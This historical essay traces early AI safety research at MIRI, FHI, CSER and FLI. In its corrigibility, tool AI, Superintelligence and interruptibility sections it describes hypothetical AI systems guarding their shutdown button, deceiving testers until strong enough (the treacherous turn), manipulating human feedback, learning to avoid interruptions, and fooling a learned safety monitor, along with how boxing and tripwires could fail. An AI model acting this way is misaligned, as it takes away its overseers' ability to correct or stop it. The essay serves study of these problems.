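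In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI produced an answer called logical induction. Their algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true, and the algorithm sets prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. These prices come to reflect patterns in mathematics long before anyone has proved them. The algorithm also learns to put roughly the right amount of trust in its own later prices, which partly provides the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for proofs. It is far too slow to use in practice.

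MIRI also worked on decision theory. Suppose two copies of the same program play a game in which each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory, a standard account of rational choice, treats the other player's move as fixed. Defecting then always pays more, so both copies defect and get $1 each. But copies of a program always make the same choice, so copies that took this into account would cooperate and get $3 each. MIRI looked for a theory that handles such cases, which matter for AI because people can copy a program and read its code. It also wanted a theory that doesn't leave an agent open to blackmail.

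### The shutdown button

The last problem in the 2013 conversation was much closer to everyday worries about AI. Yudkowsky asked for an agent that reasons about how to reach its goals but has no incentive to stop people from switching it off. MIRI later called this property corrigibility.

Steinhardt first proposed a program that checks an input every thousand steps and halts if it reads a one. Yudkowsky objected that this check was a property of the machine rather than of the mind running on it, and that the AI would build itself a new machine without the check as soon as it could. Steinhardt then suggested an AI that pursues its goal subject to the rule that it must always shut down when the signal comes. He conceded that this AI would still stop people from reaching the button so that the signal never came.

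Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and FHI researcher Stuart Armstrong took up the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). The obvious approach is to give the AI some utility (the number an agent tries to make as large as possible) for shutting down when people press the button, but it is difficult to choose how much.

In an invented example, an AI gets one unit of utility for every red block it stacks. It expects to stack 100 blocks if nobody interferes, and it thinks there is a 50% chance that people will press the button before it starts. It loses one unit of utility if it either guards the button or provokes people into pressing it.

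| Utility for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Guard the button | Get people to press it | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (too low) | 50 | 99 | −1 | Guards the button |
| 200 (too high) | 150 | 99 | 199 | Gets people to press it |
| 100 (exactly equal) | 100 | 99 | 99 | Leaves the button alone |

An AI rewarded too little for shutting down will resist its operators, while one rewarded too much is useless and perhaps dangerous, since frightening people may be the quickest way to get them to switch it off. Making shutdown worth exactly as much to the AI as continuing to run seems to solve the problem, because the AI then gains nothing by preventing a shutdown or causing one.

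But the AI is now indifferent to whether the button works. If the wire comes loose and repairing it would mean one fewer block, the AI won't repair it. If the button's casing would make a good extra block, the AI will take it. And if the AI builds a helper, it has no reason to give the helper a shutdown button.

The values also have to stay equal. If the AI finds a way to stack 150 blocks, 100 units is too little and it will start guarding the button. Armstrong had proposed a correction that continually tops up the utility of shutdown to match what the AI would expect if it carried on. Let V be the value of some plan if nobody presses the button, and p the chance that somebody does. With the correction, the plan is worth (1 − p)V + pV, which equals V. Because p drops out, the AI plans as if nobody will ever press the button, and it won't sacrifice a single block to leave its work in a safe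 state in case of shutdown.

Soares and his co-authors left the problem open. The problem shows the value of MIRI's approach, since "let people switch it off" sounds like a complete instruction until somebody tries to write it as a utility function. But Steinhardt's reservation still applies. He thought the hard version depended on several more basic problems, including how to describe an agent that is part of its own environment, and that those should come first.

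### Karnofsky's objections

Karnofsky had criticised the approach a year before the conversation, in his 2012 post about MIRI. He expected even a carefully checked Friendly AI to end in disaster, and he explained why with a comparison to cryptography taken from an online comment. Cryptographers have spent decades learning to prove that codes are secure, and they still find that a proof was wrong or that its definition of "secure" left something out. Karnofsky thought a proof of safety could fail in the same ways. It could also be correct about a set of values that turned out to be catastrophic, or the AI could have a flawed model of the world that caused no trouble until it had already changed a great deal. He wrote that launching the AI would mean "placing the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory", with no experiments beforehand.

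Muehlhauser accepted that the problem was extremely hard, and said that MIRI had put much of its effort into showing people why the first twenty solutions they thought of would fail. But he thought a theory that only lowered the risk somewhat was still worth having if there was nothing better, so Karnofsky's objection depended on there being a safer alternative.

Karnofsky proposed building what he called "tool" AI instead of agents. Both tools and agents first calculate which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool only displays it, as Google Maps displays a route and leaves the driver to decide. Karnofsky saw no reason why a tool would deceive anyone, because it wouldn't be trying to bring anything about. Almost all software could already run this way. A sufficiently capable tool could also help people solve the problem of Friendly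 AI, so he thought it made little sense to start with pure theory.

Yudkowsky answered that the instruction "just make suggestions" was still only English, and somebody would have to turn it into a program. A program that plans better than people would need to be capable of original research. His example was Rubik's Cube, where computer scientists took about thirty years to show that twenty moves can solve any position. The program would also have to explain itself. If it recommends a protein that cures cancer and nobody can check how the protein will fold, people must either trust the answer or ignore it. If its designers tell it to choose explanations that people will like, that gives it an incentive to mislead them.

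At the 2013 meeting Yudkowsky gave a more sinister example. People ask a program for a way to cure malaria, and it produces a design containing a small AI that cures malaria but also does other things. The program's explanation covers those other things, but it is so long that everyone gives up on it and runs the design anyway. Amodei thought people would catch the problem by asking the program to predict what would happen with and without the part they didn't understand. Yudkowsky agreed that this could work, as long as nobody had stopped the program from predicting far enough ahead.

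He also disputed that tools were the natural form of software. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs buy and sell in microseconds. People notice the programs that need their permission because those are the ones they deal with. Muehlhauser added that agents are more powerful, so somebody will want to build one, and a seventh team might do so even if six others were careful enough to build only tools.

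Karnofsky's remaining doubts were about MIRI itself. He thought it published little for its size, had few impressive endorsements, and avoided goals that would have let outsiders measure its progress. In 2009, when its budget was $541,080, it had lost $118,803 to theft. He also saw no good evidence for its apparent belief that its staff were unusually rational.

Muehlhauser largely agreed about the organisation's past. He said that when he phoned MIRI's advisers after taking over, most of them told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice before. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he couldn't run the organisation, and that the others he had hoped would run it hadn't managed to either. These frank admissions probably helped MIRI's reputation with Karnofsky more than a defence would have.

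The turn to mathematics also partly met this objection, whether or not MIRI intended it to. People outside an organisation can check its theorems, and Open Philanthropy later asked outside experts to review MIRI's papers. But checking a theorem only establishes that it is true, and Karnofsky's larger doubt was whether the theorems would ever matter.

### The case for gradual, statistical work

Steinhardt thought the complexity of AI was a reason to rely less on proof. A Mars rover can come with strong guarantees partly because so little on Mars can disturb it. An AI in the ordinary world will face far more situations than its designers can describe, and he thought statistical methods could be very robust without strong assumptions about them.

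Steinhardt and Amodei also suggested how an AI could acquire good goals. Steinhardt described systems that watched an expert drive and inferred the driver's goals. These systems chose among a limited set of possible goals, built from features such as how bumpy or slippery the road was. Yudkowsky pointed out that people had supplied the features, and that nobody could list the ingredients of human morality in the same way. Amodei suggested that an AI could explain its proposed steps and get feedback from people on whether the steps made sense. Yudkowsky expected a powerful system to manipulate the people giving the feedback.

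This came from a disagreement over whether safety and usefulness go together. Amodei thought that many potentially dangerous AIs would have flaws that stopped them from working at all, so ordinary engineering would eliminate them. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI has to work in order to be safe, but he saw no reason why a working AI would have to be safe.

Steinhardt returned to the subject in January 2014, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) summarised. He said he would explain AI safety to other researchers by pointing to the harm that badly engineered systems cause and to society's growing reliance on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted a piece along those lines, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but that the framing didn't appeal to some people. The framing would have brought MIRI closer to what AI researchers already cared about, but it would also have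 presented the problem as a larger version of a familiar one, which Yudkowsky didn't believe it was.

### How the arguments look now

When neural networks came up in 2013, Yudkowsky said, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him they were the hottest thing around. Steinhardt was right, and the mistake hurt MIRI's programme. Developers train today's leading systems on huge amounts of data instead of writing them by hand. They don't type in a utility function, and nobody can reliably read a system's goals from the billions of numbers inside it. A proof that an agent will keep its utility function therefore hardly applies to such a system, and no leading company appears to rely on MIRI's work on the Löbian obstacle or logical induction to make its products safe. Some MIRI researchers did add an agenda aimed at machine learning in 2016.

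Yudkowsky's view of the people who would build AI has held up better. He told the meeting that researchers first look for methods that work, then try to understand them, and use them anyway if understanding proves difficult. Steinhardt thought that finding methods and understanding them progressed together. Researchers have since put serious effort into studying how neural networks work internally, but companies have used the networks without waiting for that research to finish.

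In practice, companies try to make their systems safe much as Steinhardt and Amodei proposed. They train a system, test it, collect people's judgements of its behaviour and train it again. Amodei helped to develop this use of human feedback at OpenAI with Paul Christiano, who had worked on mathematical logic with MIRI in 2012 and 2013. The method works well enough that enormous numbers of people use the resulting systems every day. Steinhardt also predicted that an AI would learn human concepts of value, if only to predict what people would do, and language models can discuss those concepts at length. But he and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would not automatically act on such knowledge.

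The successes don't settle the argument about context change, because they come from systems that people can still correct and Yudkowsky's prediction was about systems that people can't correct. This makes the prediction hard to refute in advance and so weakens it as a guide to research, though it may still be true.

Karnofsky's idea of a tool fitted the first popular chatbots fairly well. They produced text, and a person decided what to do with it. They also became very capable without any obvious overall goal, which counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's estimate that a goal-free question-answerer would take fifty years longer to build than a Friendly AI. But companies soon let the same systems browse, run code and carry out long tasks by themselves, because customers wanted the work done and not just advice about it. Most of the industry ended up in the position of Muehlhauser's seventh team.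 Karnofsky had also expected a tool to lay out its reasoning clearly, which neural networks don't do reliably.

People now use AI to help with safety research, as Karnofsky hoped. They also use it to write code for later AI systems, as Yudkowsky expected. But Steinhardt thought that AI below human level would have little effect on the development of later systems, according to the summary of the 2013 conversation.

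MIRI no longer expects its own technical work to succeed in time. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, quoted Soares's 2020 judgement that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". Soares was judging a new, engineering-heavy programme, not agent foundations, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale. But Bourgon also wrote that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed. Yudkowsky and Soares now think humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting the technical problem.

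MIRI now puts its campaign for a halt to AI development ahead of its research, and that campaign depends on persuading governments. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky said that AI was more than governments could handle, and Karnofsky strongly disagreed. Bourgon reported that in 2023 policymakers and the public were more receptive than MIRI had expected. That year he attended a US Senate forum, where Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, began by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

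## Why did Oxford and Cambridge study AI alongside other risks?

MIRI started from AI, while FHI at Oxford and CSER at Cambridge started from existential risk in general and treated AI as one danger among several. AI gradually became FHI's largest topic, but it was still a small part of CSER's published work in 2018.

### How FHI came to AI

FHI's first major project, ENHANCE, was an EU-funded study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement, and had little to do with catastrophe. FHI staff worked on it from 2006 to 2008, and Oxford's share dealt with improving people's mental abilities. According to Sandberg, they wrote what the grant required while keeping some time for the questions that interested them more.

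Human enhancement was related to AI because both raise the question of what happens when something thinks better than people do now. In May 2007 FHI held a workshop on whole brain emulation, which would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run a copy of it as software. Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for the technology the next year. If somebody sped up or improved such a copy, the result would be partly an enhanced human and partly an AI.

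*Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, covered AI alongside dangers such as asteroid impacts, nuclear war, totalitarianism and advanced nanotechnology (Ough, *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, 2025). AI was also one of several topics at FHI's 2008 conference, where Yudkowsky spoke. Sandberg considers the conference an important step in building an academic community around these risks.

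By 2010 the academic debate on enhancement had settled into fairly fixed positions, and FHI's researchers thought more work on it would matter less than work on AI or global catastrophes. Bostrom was already struggling with the AI chapter that became *Superintelligence*. He circulated an early manuscript at FHI's Winter Intelligence conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk. A study group at FHI discussed the draft as Bostrom wrote it, and its members turned some of the discussions into their own papers. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to do technical research on AI safety.

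FHI held a second Winter Intelligence conference in December 2012, alongside the AGI researchers' annual meeting. The two events brought people who wanted to build human-level AI to the same place as people who worried about it.

The Future of Humanity Institute's technical reports show the change of emphasis. Its *Archived Papers* page lists three from 2008, none mainly about AI unless brain emulation counts. Five of the twelve from 2010 to 2017 are about AI, while others cover subjects such as insurance models and survival through backup copies. FHI used these reports for work that was too short, technical or unusual for a journal, so they are not a representative sample of its publications.

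According to Sandberg, FHI's researchers typically looked for a neglected topic, showed that progress on it was possible, drew other people into a field with a research agenda, and then left the field to them. With AI, showing that progress was possible took some effort, because many AI researchers doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. FHI's staff responded by regularly submitting papers to ordinary AI conferences.

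In 2006 Bostrom called FHI's research agenda "opportunistic", meaning that it chose questions that were open to analysis and whose answers would help humanity most. MIRI also chose some of its problems because people could make progress on them, but it stayed within one subject, while FHI could drop a subject altogether, as it largely did with enhancement.

FHI's researchers most wanted to find "crucial considerations", facts or arguments that would change which course of action is best. Sandberg compares such a discovery to realising that one has been holding the map upside down. The search for these considerations was the core of what FHI later called macrostrategy, the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term prospects.

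Bostrom told Ough that, when hiring, he wanted brainpower and a willingness to work where nobody had yet established a method. Staff had no teaching duties, but their contracts lasted only two or three years, and FHI offered extensions to perhaps 30% of staff. The researchers approached problems in different ways. Ord tried to put numbers on everything, while Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, began with a blueprint and worked towards the practical details.

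### The argument of *Superintelligence*

According to Ough, Bostrom habitually sorted vague ideas into categories. He built much of *Superintelligence* this way, listing the possibilities at each stage, comparing them and asking what would follow from each.

Bostrom begins with five paths to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations. The list draws on most of what FHI had studied. He expected biological enhancement to be possible but slow. He and Carl Shulman, an FHI researcher, had estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos might add about eleven points of IQ, but the children would need decades to grow up. He thought AI would probably reach superintelligence first. Having several paths strengthens the argument, because superintelligence would still be possible if one of them failed.

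Bostrom gives a formula for how fast a machine would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The rate of improvement equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard each further gain is to get.

If the system does most of its own design work, the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the system improves at a steady pace and there is no explosion. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. Good's argument therefore depends on recalcitrance, which nobody had measured. Bostrom gave reasons why it might be low near human level. For example, researchers might lack only one key insight,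 or existing computers might already be more powerful than the right program would need.

After a fast rise, the leading project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let it dominate the world. Bostrom calls a world with a single decision-maker at the top a singleton. After a slower rise, several powerful AIs might compete, which Bostrom also saw as dangerous. For example, if companies can copy digital workers cheaply, competition could push wages down to the cost of running a computer.

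He then asks how anyone could control such a machine. His best-known example is an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, which turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. Asking for exactly one million paperclips doesn't solve the problem. Burden et al. explain that the AI could never be completely certain it had made a million, so it would have a reason to keep counting, and to turn the planet into a machine for counting them. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, which means achieving the stated goal in a way the AI's designers never wanted.

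Testing might not reveal the problem either. A weak AI with bad goals has a reason to cooperate until it is strong enough to stop cooperating, a change Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Such an AI might deliberately deceive its testers, but in Yudkowsky's similar problem of context change, the smile-producing AI could pass its tests without meaning to deceive anyone.

Bostrom divides the possible safeguards into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants.

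| Kind | Method | How it works | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Restrict the AI's contact with the world | It may persuade the people it talks to |
| Capability control | Incentives | Make cooperation serve the AI's goals | It may become able to seize the reward |
| Capability control | Stunting | Limit its hardware or information | It may be too weak to be useful |
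| Capability control | Tripwires | Shut it down at signs of danger | It may learn to avoid the tests |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Write down a goal or a set of rules | Perverse instantiation |
| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Give it modest goals with little effect on the world | "Little effect" is hard to define |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Give it a way of working out good goals | Everything depends on that procedure |
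| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Start from a mind with decent motives and make it smarter | The motives may change on the way |

Bostrom thought capability control could at best help temporarily, since people would eventually want to use the machine. He took indirect normativity more seriously. The leading version was Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes agreed. Burden et al. point out that Yudkowsky left it unclear how much agreement this would require.

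In the last part of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wanted people to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones before superintelligence arrives. He thought the order in which technologies arrive mattered, because a safe superintelligence could help humanity deal with nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. He could only make this comparison because he had studied both.

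The categories in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* make it easier for readers to say which parts they disagree with. A reader can think a fast takeoff unlikely and still accept Bostrom's account of perverse instantiation. But listing possibilities doesn't establish how likely any of them is, and readers can mistake a long list of ways to fail for proof that failure is probable. Much of the book also depends on the assumption that a superintelligence would consistently pursue a goal.

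Drexler, who worked at FHI, challenged that assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that a collection of specialised AI services could provide most of the benefits, with little need for a single agent with its own goals.

### Interrupting a machine that learns

FHI's technical researchers worked on several of the safeguards in Bostrom's scheme, including boxing and ways of learning people's values. In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, about a practical problem in reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning program tries different actions and comes to prefer those that earn more reward. Its supervisors will sometimes have to take over, and the program may treat their interruptions as part of the task.

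Orseau and Armstrong's example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or do the more important job of fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, people have to bring the robot back in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sorting earns 10 points and a completed trip outside earns 16, but people cut half the trips short and those earn nothing. A trip then earns 8 points on average, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, even though its designers still want it to go out.

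Whether the robot learns this depends on the algorithm. Two standard ones are Sarsa and Q-learning. Sarsa bases an action's value on what the robot actually does next, including anything people make it do, so it would value going outside at 8. Q-learning bases the value on the best thing the robot could do next, so it will value going outside at 16 if the robot completes enough trips to find out what they earn.

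Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it would eventually do as well as possible once the interruptions stopped. They proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes so with a simple change. The result mainly requires that the learner still gets enough chances to explore, so people can interrupt it more and more reliably over time, but not every time from the start.

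The agent in MIRI's *Corrigibility* paper models the effects of its shutdown button and uses that model to plan. Orseau and Armstrong's result applied to Q-learning, which needs no such model and which AI researchers were already using. Those researchers could also extend the result without accepting any view about superintelligence. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended it to several programs learning together. The contrast with MIRI is only partial, because Orseau and Armstrong also proved a version of their result for an ideal learner that no real computer could run.

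The result is narrower than the word "safely" suggests, because it covers only interruptions that replace one of the robot's actions with another. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains that if people switch the robot off and it stops earning rewards, it again has a reason to keep them away from the switch. The result also doesn't cover a system that can foresee an interruption and plan to prevent it, the case that worried MIRI.

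FHI researchers also ran experiments. In 2017 William Saunders, Owain Evans and colleagues had a person spend about four hours watching a program learn to play Atari games and blocking any disastrous move. They then trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions. The second program prevented every disaster that was simple to recognise, but only some of the more complicated ones, because the first program found situations that fooled it. The researchers concluded that their method would need an impossible amount of human labour in harder settings.

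### CSER's programme

CSER's founders wanted many disciplines in one place partly because no existing discipline was responsible for the problem. Price told the University of Cambridge that people might dismiss some of these dangers as science fiction, which would add to the danger if it kept researchers from studying them seriously. He hoped experts from different fields would work on them together at CSER.

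The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's main research programme began in October 2015 with a three-year grant of $2,744,668, according to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. Price directed it. The plan was to start with a rough model of how to study and manage extreme technological risks, try parts of it out and learn from the failures. The programme's hypothesis, according to the centre's *Managing Extreme Technological Risks* page, is that studying these risks together in one centre, with strong links to technologists and policymakers, will lead to new insights.

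In the Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, Price described the overall goal as writing a metaphorical manual for managing these risks. Rees added that CSER wanted "more and better-directed technology".

CSER reported that it grew from one researcher to eight in the year to August 2016 (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2016). They worked on subjects including decision theory, biological risk, disaster law, population ethics and the culture of science. CSER also set up discussions and joint projects with Cambridge groups studying synthetic biology, food security, conservation, international law and machine learning.

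Much of the work took place in small workshops. One in October 2016 was about gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population because nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit them. CSER brought together biologists developing the technology, including Kevin Esvelt of MIT, and people who studied policy and the life sciences.

Other workshops used horizon scanning, the search for opportunities and threats before most people notice them. William Sutherland, a Cambridge conservation scientist, already used it to find new threats to wildlife. CSER planned a scan of bioengineering in 2016 and published it with its partners the next year. The participants collected 70 possible issues, discussed and ranked them in several rounds, and kept 20 that were new, potentially global in effect and little known outside the field.

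Bonnie Wintle, who ran much of this work at CSER, also helped develop a method for getting numerical estimates from experts. Each expert looks into a question and gives a private estimate. The experts then see one another's answers, discuss why they differ and privately revise their own. The organisers average the results. This limits the influence of whoever talks most confidently, but the experts still need to know something about the question.

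Shahar Avin led another project, which classified disasters by which of the systems people need for survival they would damage. A nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption and an asteroid impact could all put enough dust or soot into the air to ruin harvests. Studying the food system could therefore lead to a remedy that helps in all three cases, which someone who studies only how to prevent eruptions might miss.

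Little of this concerned AI. CSER's summer 2016 update lists ten current research areas, and AI appears in two of them, decision theory and milestones in AI progress. Only one of the seven workshops planned for that autumn was about AI risk or policy, although another was to use machine learning to study the climate. The programme's web page lists nearly thirty papers, videos and other outputs, some from after 2018, and none has AI risk in its title.

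CSER's *Quarterly Report April 2017* mentions a workshop on AI risk scenarios alongside others on biological risks, geoengineering and decision theory. Its *Six Month Report* (2018) reports seventeen papers and a book, and names the malicious use of AI, environmental risk and bioengineering as three subjects that had attracted wide attention.

The titles of CSER's publications probably understate its interest in AI. Four of the six additional priorities it set for 2016–17 involved AI, though it listed one of these, on cybersecurity, only as a possibility. One outside reviewer guessed in 2017 that a bit less than half of its budget went to AI. CSER had also just helped launch the separate Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which took over some of the AI work. Even so, anyone wanting to learn about AI safety in 2017 would have found little to read from CSER.

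### Breadth or focus

An institute that studies several risks can discover that it is working on the wrong one, while an institute that studies only AI has few occasions to ask whether pandemics matter more. FHI moved from human enhancement to AI after comparing the two.

Comparing risks also gives a reason to worry about technology. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If natural disasters had a one in 10,000 chance of wiping them out each year, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. The annual natural risk is therefore almost certainly below one in 10,000. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall published a careful version of this argument in 2019. It supports FHI's view that most existential risk comes from people. However, the calculation can be biased, because nobody would be around to do it if humanity had died out. FHI spent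 years studying this kind of bias.

Some of FHI's methods applied to many risks. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth, but there is a one in a thousand chance that they have made a serious mistake. If the risk would be one in a thousand when the calculation is wrong, the possibility of a mistake contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand used this reasoning to criticise safety assessments of particle accelerators. It applies equally to a proof that an AI is safe, and it generalises Karnofsky's objection to MIRI's plans.

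Another example is what Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten well-meaning laboratories could each publish a dangerous discovery, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With thirty laboratories it is nearly 79%. The calculation is the same whether the discovery is a virus or a powerful AI system.

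An institute that studies several risks also depends less on any one prediction. The rise of neural networks set back MIRI's programme but did not affect research on biological risks. In early 2020 FHI's biosafety team was quick to notice the new coronavirus and warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. FHI researchers later contributed to a widely cited study of which government measures reduced the virus's spread.

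Spreading a small staff over many subjects leaves less time for each. In 2016 CSER had fewer researchers than research areas. FHI published 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, and even then some people worried that it lacked focus. A staff member blamed restricted grants, which obliged researchers to work on less important problems. FHI later spent several years studying risk models with the insurer Amlin, which Sandberg calls useful but not a natural fit.

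Methods developed for other risks may not work for AI. Researchers can learn about earthquakes and pandemics from past ones, but there has never been a superintelligence to study. Food reserves would help people survive a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war, but a hostile superintelligence could take the food. Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared superintelligence more than any other danger, and if they were right about it, general preparations for disaster would help least against it.

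Studying many risks also left less time for in-depth technical work. FHI had only a few people working on technical AI safety in the early 2010s, and it often relied on collaborators elsewhere, as Armstrong did with Orseau. An outside reviewer who compared the AI safety papers of 2016 for donors was more confident that FHI's would be useful, because they dealt with the problem more directly, but thought MIRI's were harder to replace, since hardly anybody else would have written them. MIRI spent about $1.75m that year, while FHI spent about $1.4m, which also covered its work on other risks.

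The history of *Superintelligence* supports both studying AI alongside other risks and studying it on its own. Bostrom came to the subject through a broad survey of risks, but writing the book took years of work on AI.

FHI's researchers also expected to hand some problems on to others before finishing them. Ough writes that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano both spent time at FHI before helping to develop training with human feedback. That was a success by FHI's own standard of handing topics on, though the work took place at OpenAI and DeepMind.

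## How did the Future of Life Institute draw in mainstream AI researchers?

Unlike FHI, FLI ran no research group. It brought AI researchers together, asked them to sign public statements and gave them grants. According to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016), FLI spent $2.9m in 2015, 89% of it on AI research grants. Its board and volunteers did nearly all the administration unpaid.

In the annual report, Tegmark, FLI's president, wrote that people learned to use fire safely largely by making mistakes, but that planning ahead was a better strategy for nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI. For AI, that meant involving the people who would build it. In a review of the year on FLI's website, titled *2015*, Conn (2015) recalled that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before FLI's first conference.

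### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The conference ran in San Juan from the evening of 2 January 2015 to lunch on 5 January. Tallinn paid for it. FLI spent about 5% of its 2015 budget, or roughly $145,000, on conferences, mostly this one.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all eleven members of the scientific organising committee. Tegmark was the only FLI founder among them. The others included the three founders of DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. AI researchers who would have ignored an invitation from a physicist or a philosopher had good reason to accept one from these people.

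FLI counted 79 participants. Going by the names under the group photograph, about a quarter of them, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Price, had founded or worked for one of the four institutes. The rest included AI researchers from universities and companies, economists, lawyers, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the novelist Vernor Vinge.

FLI barred journalists from the conference and did not make it public until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It also applied what it called Chatham House Rules. The usual rule lets people repeat what they heard as long as they don't reveal who said it, but FLI also promised not to share anybody's talk or remarks without permission. Researchers who were afraid of seeming unserious could therefore discuss the subject for three days without risking sensational press coverage.

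The programme led up to superintelligence gradually. On Saturday morning, speakers introduced AI's effects on the law and the economy, the routes to human-level AI, and the long-term future. The afternoon session covered jobs and economic growth. On Sunday morning, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and others discussed how and when somebody might build human-level AI, and the organisers asked them to leave the machines' goals and ethics for later.

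Those questions came up at four o'clock, in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel. Monday morning's session was about law and ethics, including who should be liable when a self-driving car kills somebody. The organisers also left more than two hours free on each of the two full days for conversations on the beach.

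The argument about an intelligence explosion, which MIRI had worked on for over a decade, therefore took up one of the five sessions. A researcher who thought the idea absurd could still attend the other four, and heard the case for it after spending a day and a half with the people making it.

Some participants from outside FLI were impressed. According to Timelines Wiki, Nate Soares of MIRI later called the conference a turning point, after which academics began to take AI risk seriously. Open Philanthropy's programme officer, Howie Lempel, also attended, and its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) praised FLI for organising the event quickly, attracting an impressive group and getting a decisive result. Both organisations already wanted more work on AI risk, so they were likely to welcome the conference. Karnofsky's view is stronger evidence because he had been a critic and the conference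 helped to win him over, but he was a funder, and FLI mainly wanted to reach AI researchers.

### The open letters

By the end of the conference, nearly everyone there had signed an open letter, according to Conn. The signatories argued that because AI research had been so successful, it was now important to also study how to make AI robust and beneficial, and that researchers could start some of this work immediately. An attached document gave examples.

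The letter's request was modest. In *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, Brustein (2023) described the conference's documents as mostly upbeat in tone. The letter listed some possible disruptions but also raised the hope of ending disease and poverty, and it did not mention human extinction.

FLI then let anyone sign the letter. More than 8,600 people had signed by the end of the year, including the founders of DeepMind and leading AI researchers at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft.

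FLI used open letters twice more in 2015. In July it worked with Russell and the computer scientist Toby Walsh on a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Over 21,000 people signed it, including more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers. A letter on AI's effects on the economy, led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, got just over 1,000 signatures. The weapons letter was much more demanding than the first one because it called on governments to give something up, so its support showed that AI researchers were willing to sign more than bland statements. But the danger it described was easy to picture and did not depend on superintelligence.

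### The grants

At the end of the conference, Musk announced that he would give FLI $10m for research. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that the agreement among so many leading researchers had moved him to donate. But Musk had warned publicly about AI the year before and had just spoken in the session on the intelligence explosion, so the letter probably gave him an occasion to act on a worry he already had.

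FLI published a call for proposals the same month and offered about $6m in a first round. The full text, in FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, was blunter than the open letter, warning that AI might replace humans "on the job market and perhaps altogether".

Applicants had to show that their research would make AI more robust or beneficial, since plenty of other funders would pay to make it more capable. FLI gave priority to work that would still be useful if AI became far more capable. It also accepted work on near-term problems if solving them was likely to be an important first step towards solving long-term ones. Computer scientists could therefore apply even if they had never worked on superintelligence, and perhaps even if they didn't believe in it.

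FLI awarded project grants in two stages. Applicants first sent in a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV by 1 March. A panel then invited the most promising applicants to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed these confidentially, and a panel of scientists met in late June to choose the winners. FLI received nearly 300 applications for a total of $105m, and on 1 July it announced that 37 teams would share about $7m.

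Some of this money came from Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000 because it thought $6m was too little for the number of good proposals. The extra money also solved a problem with Musk's money, which FLI had to pay out in three equal yearly instalments. Projects lasting only one or two years would have left some of the later instalments unspent.

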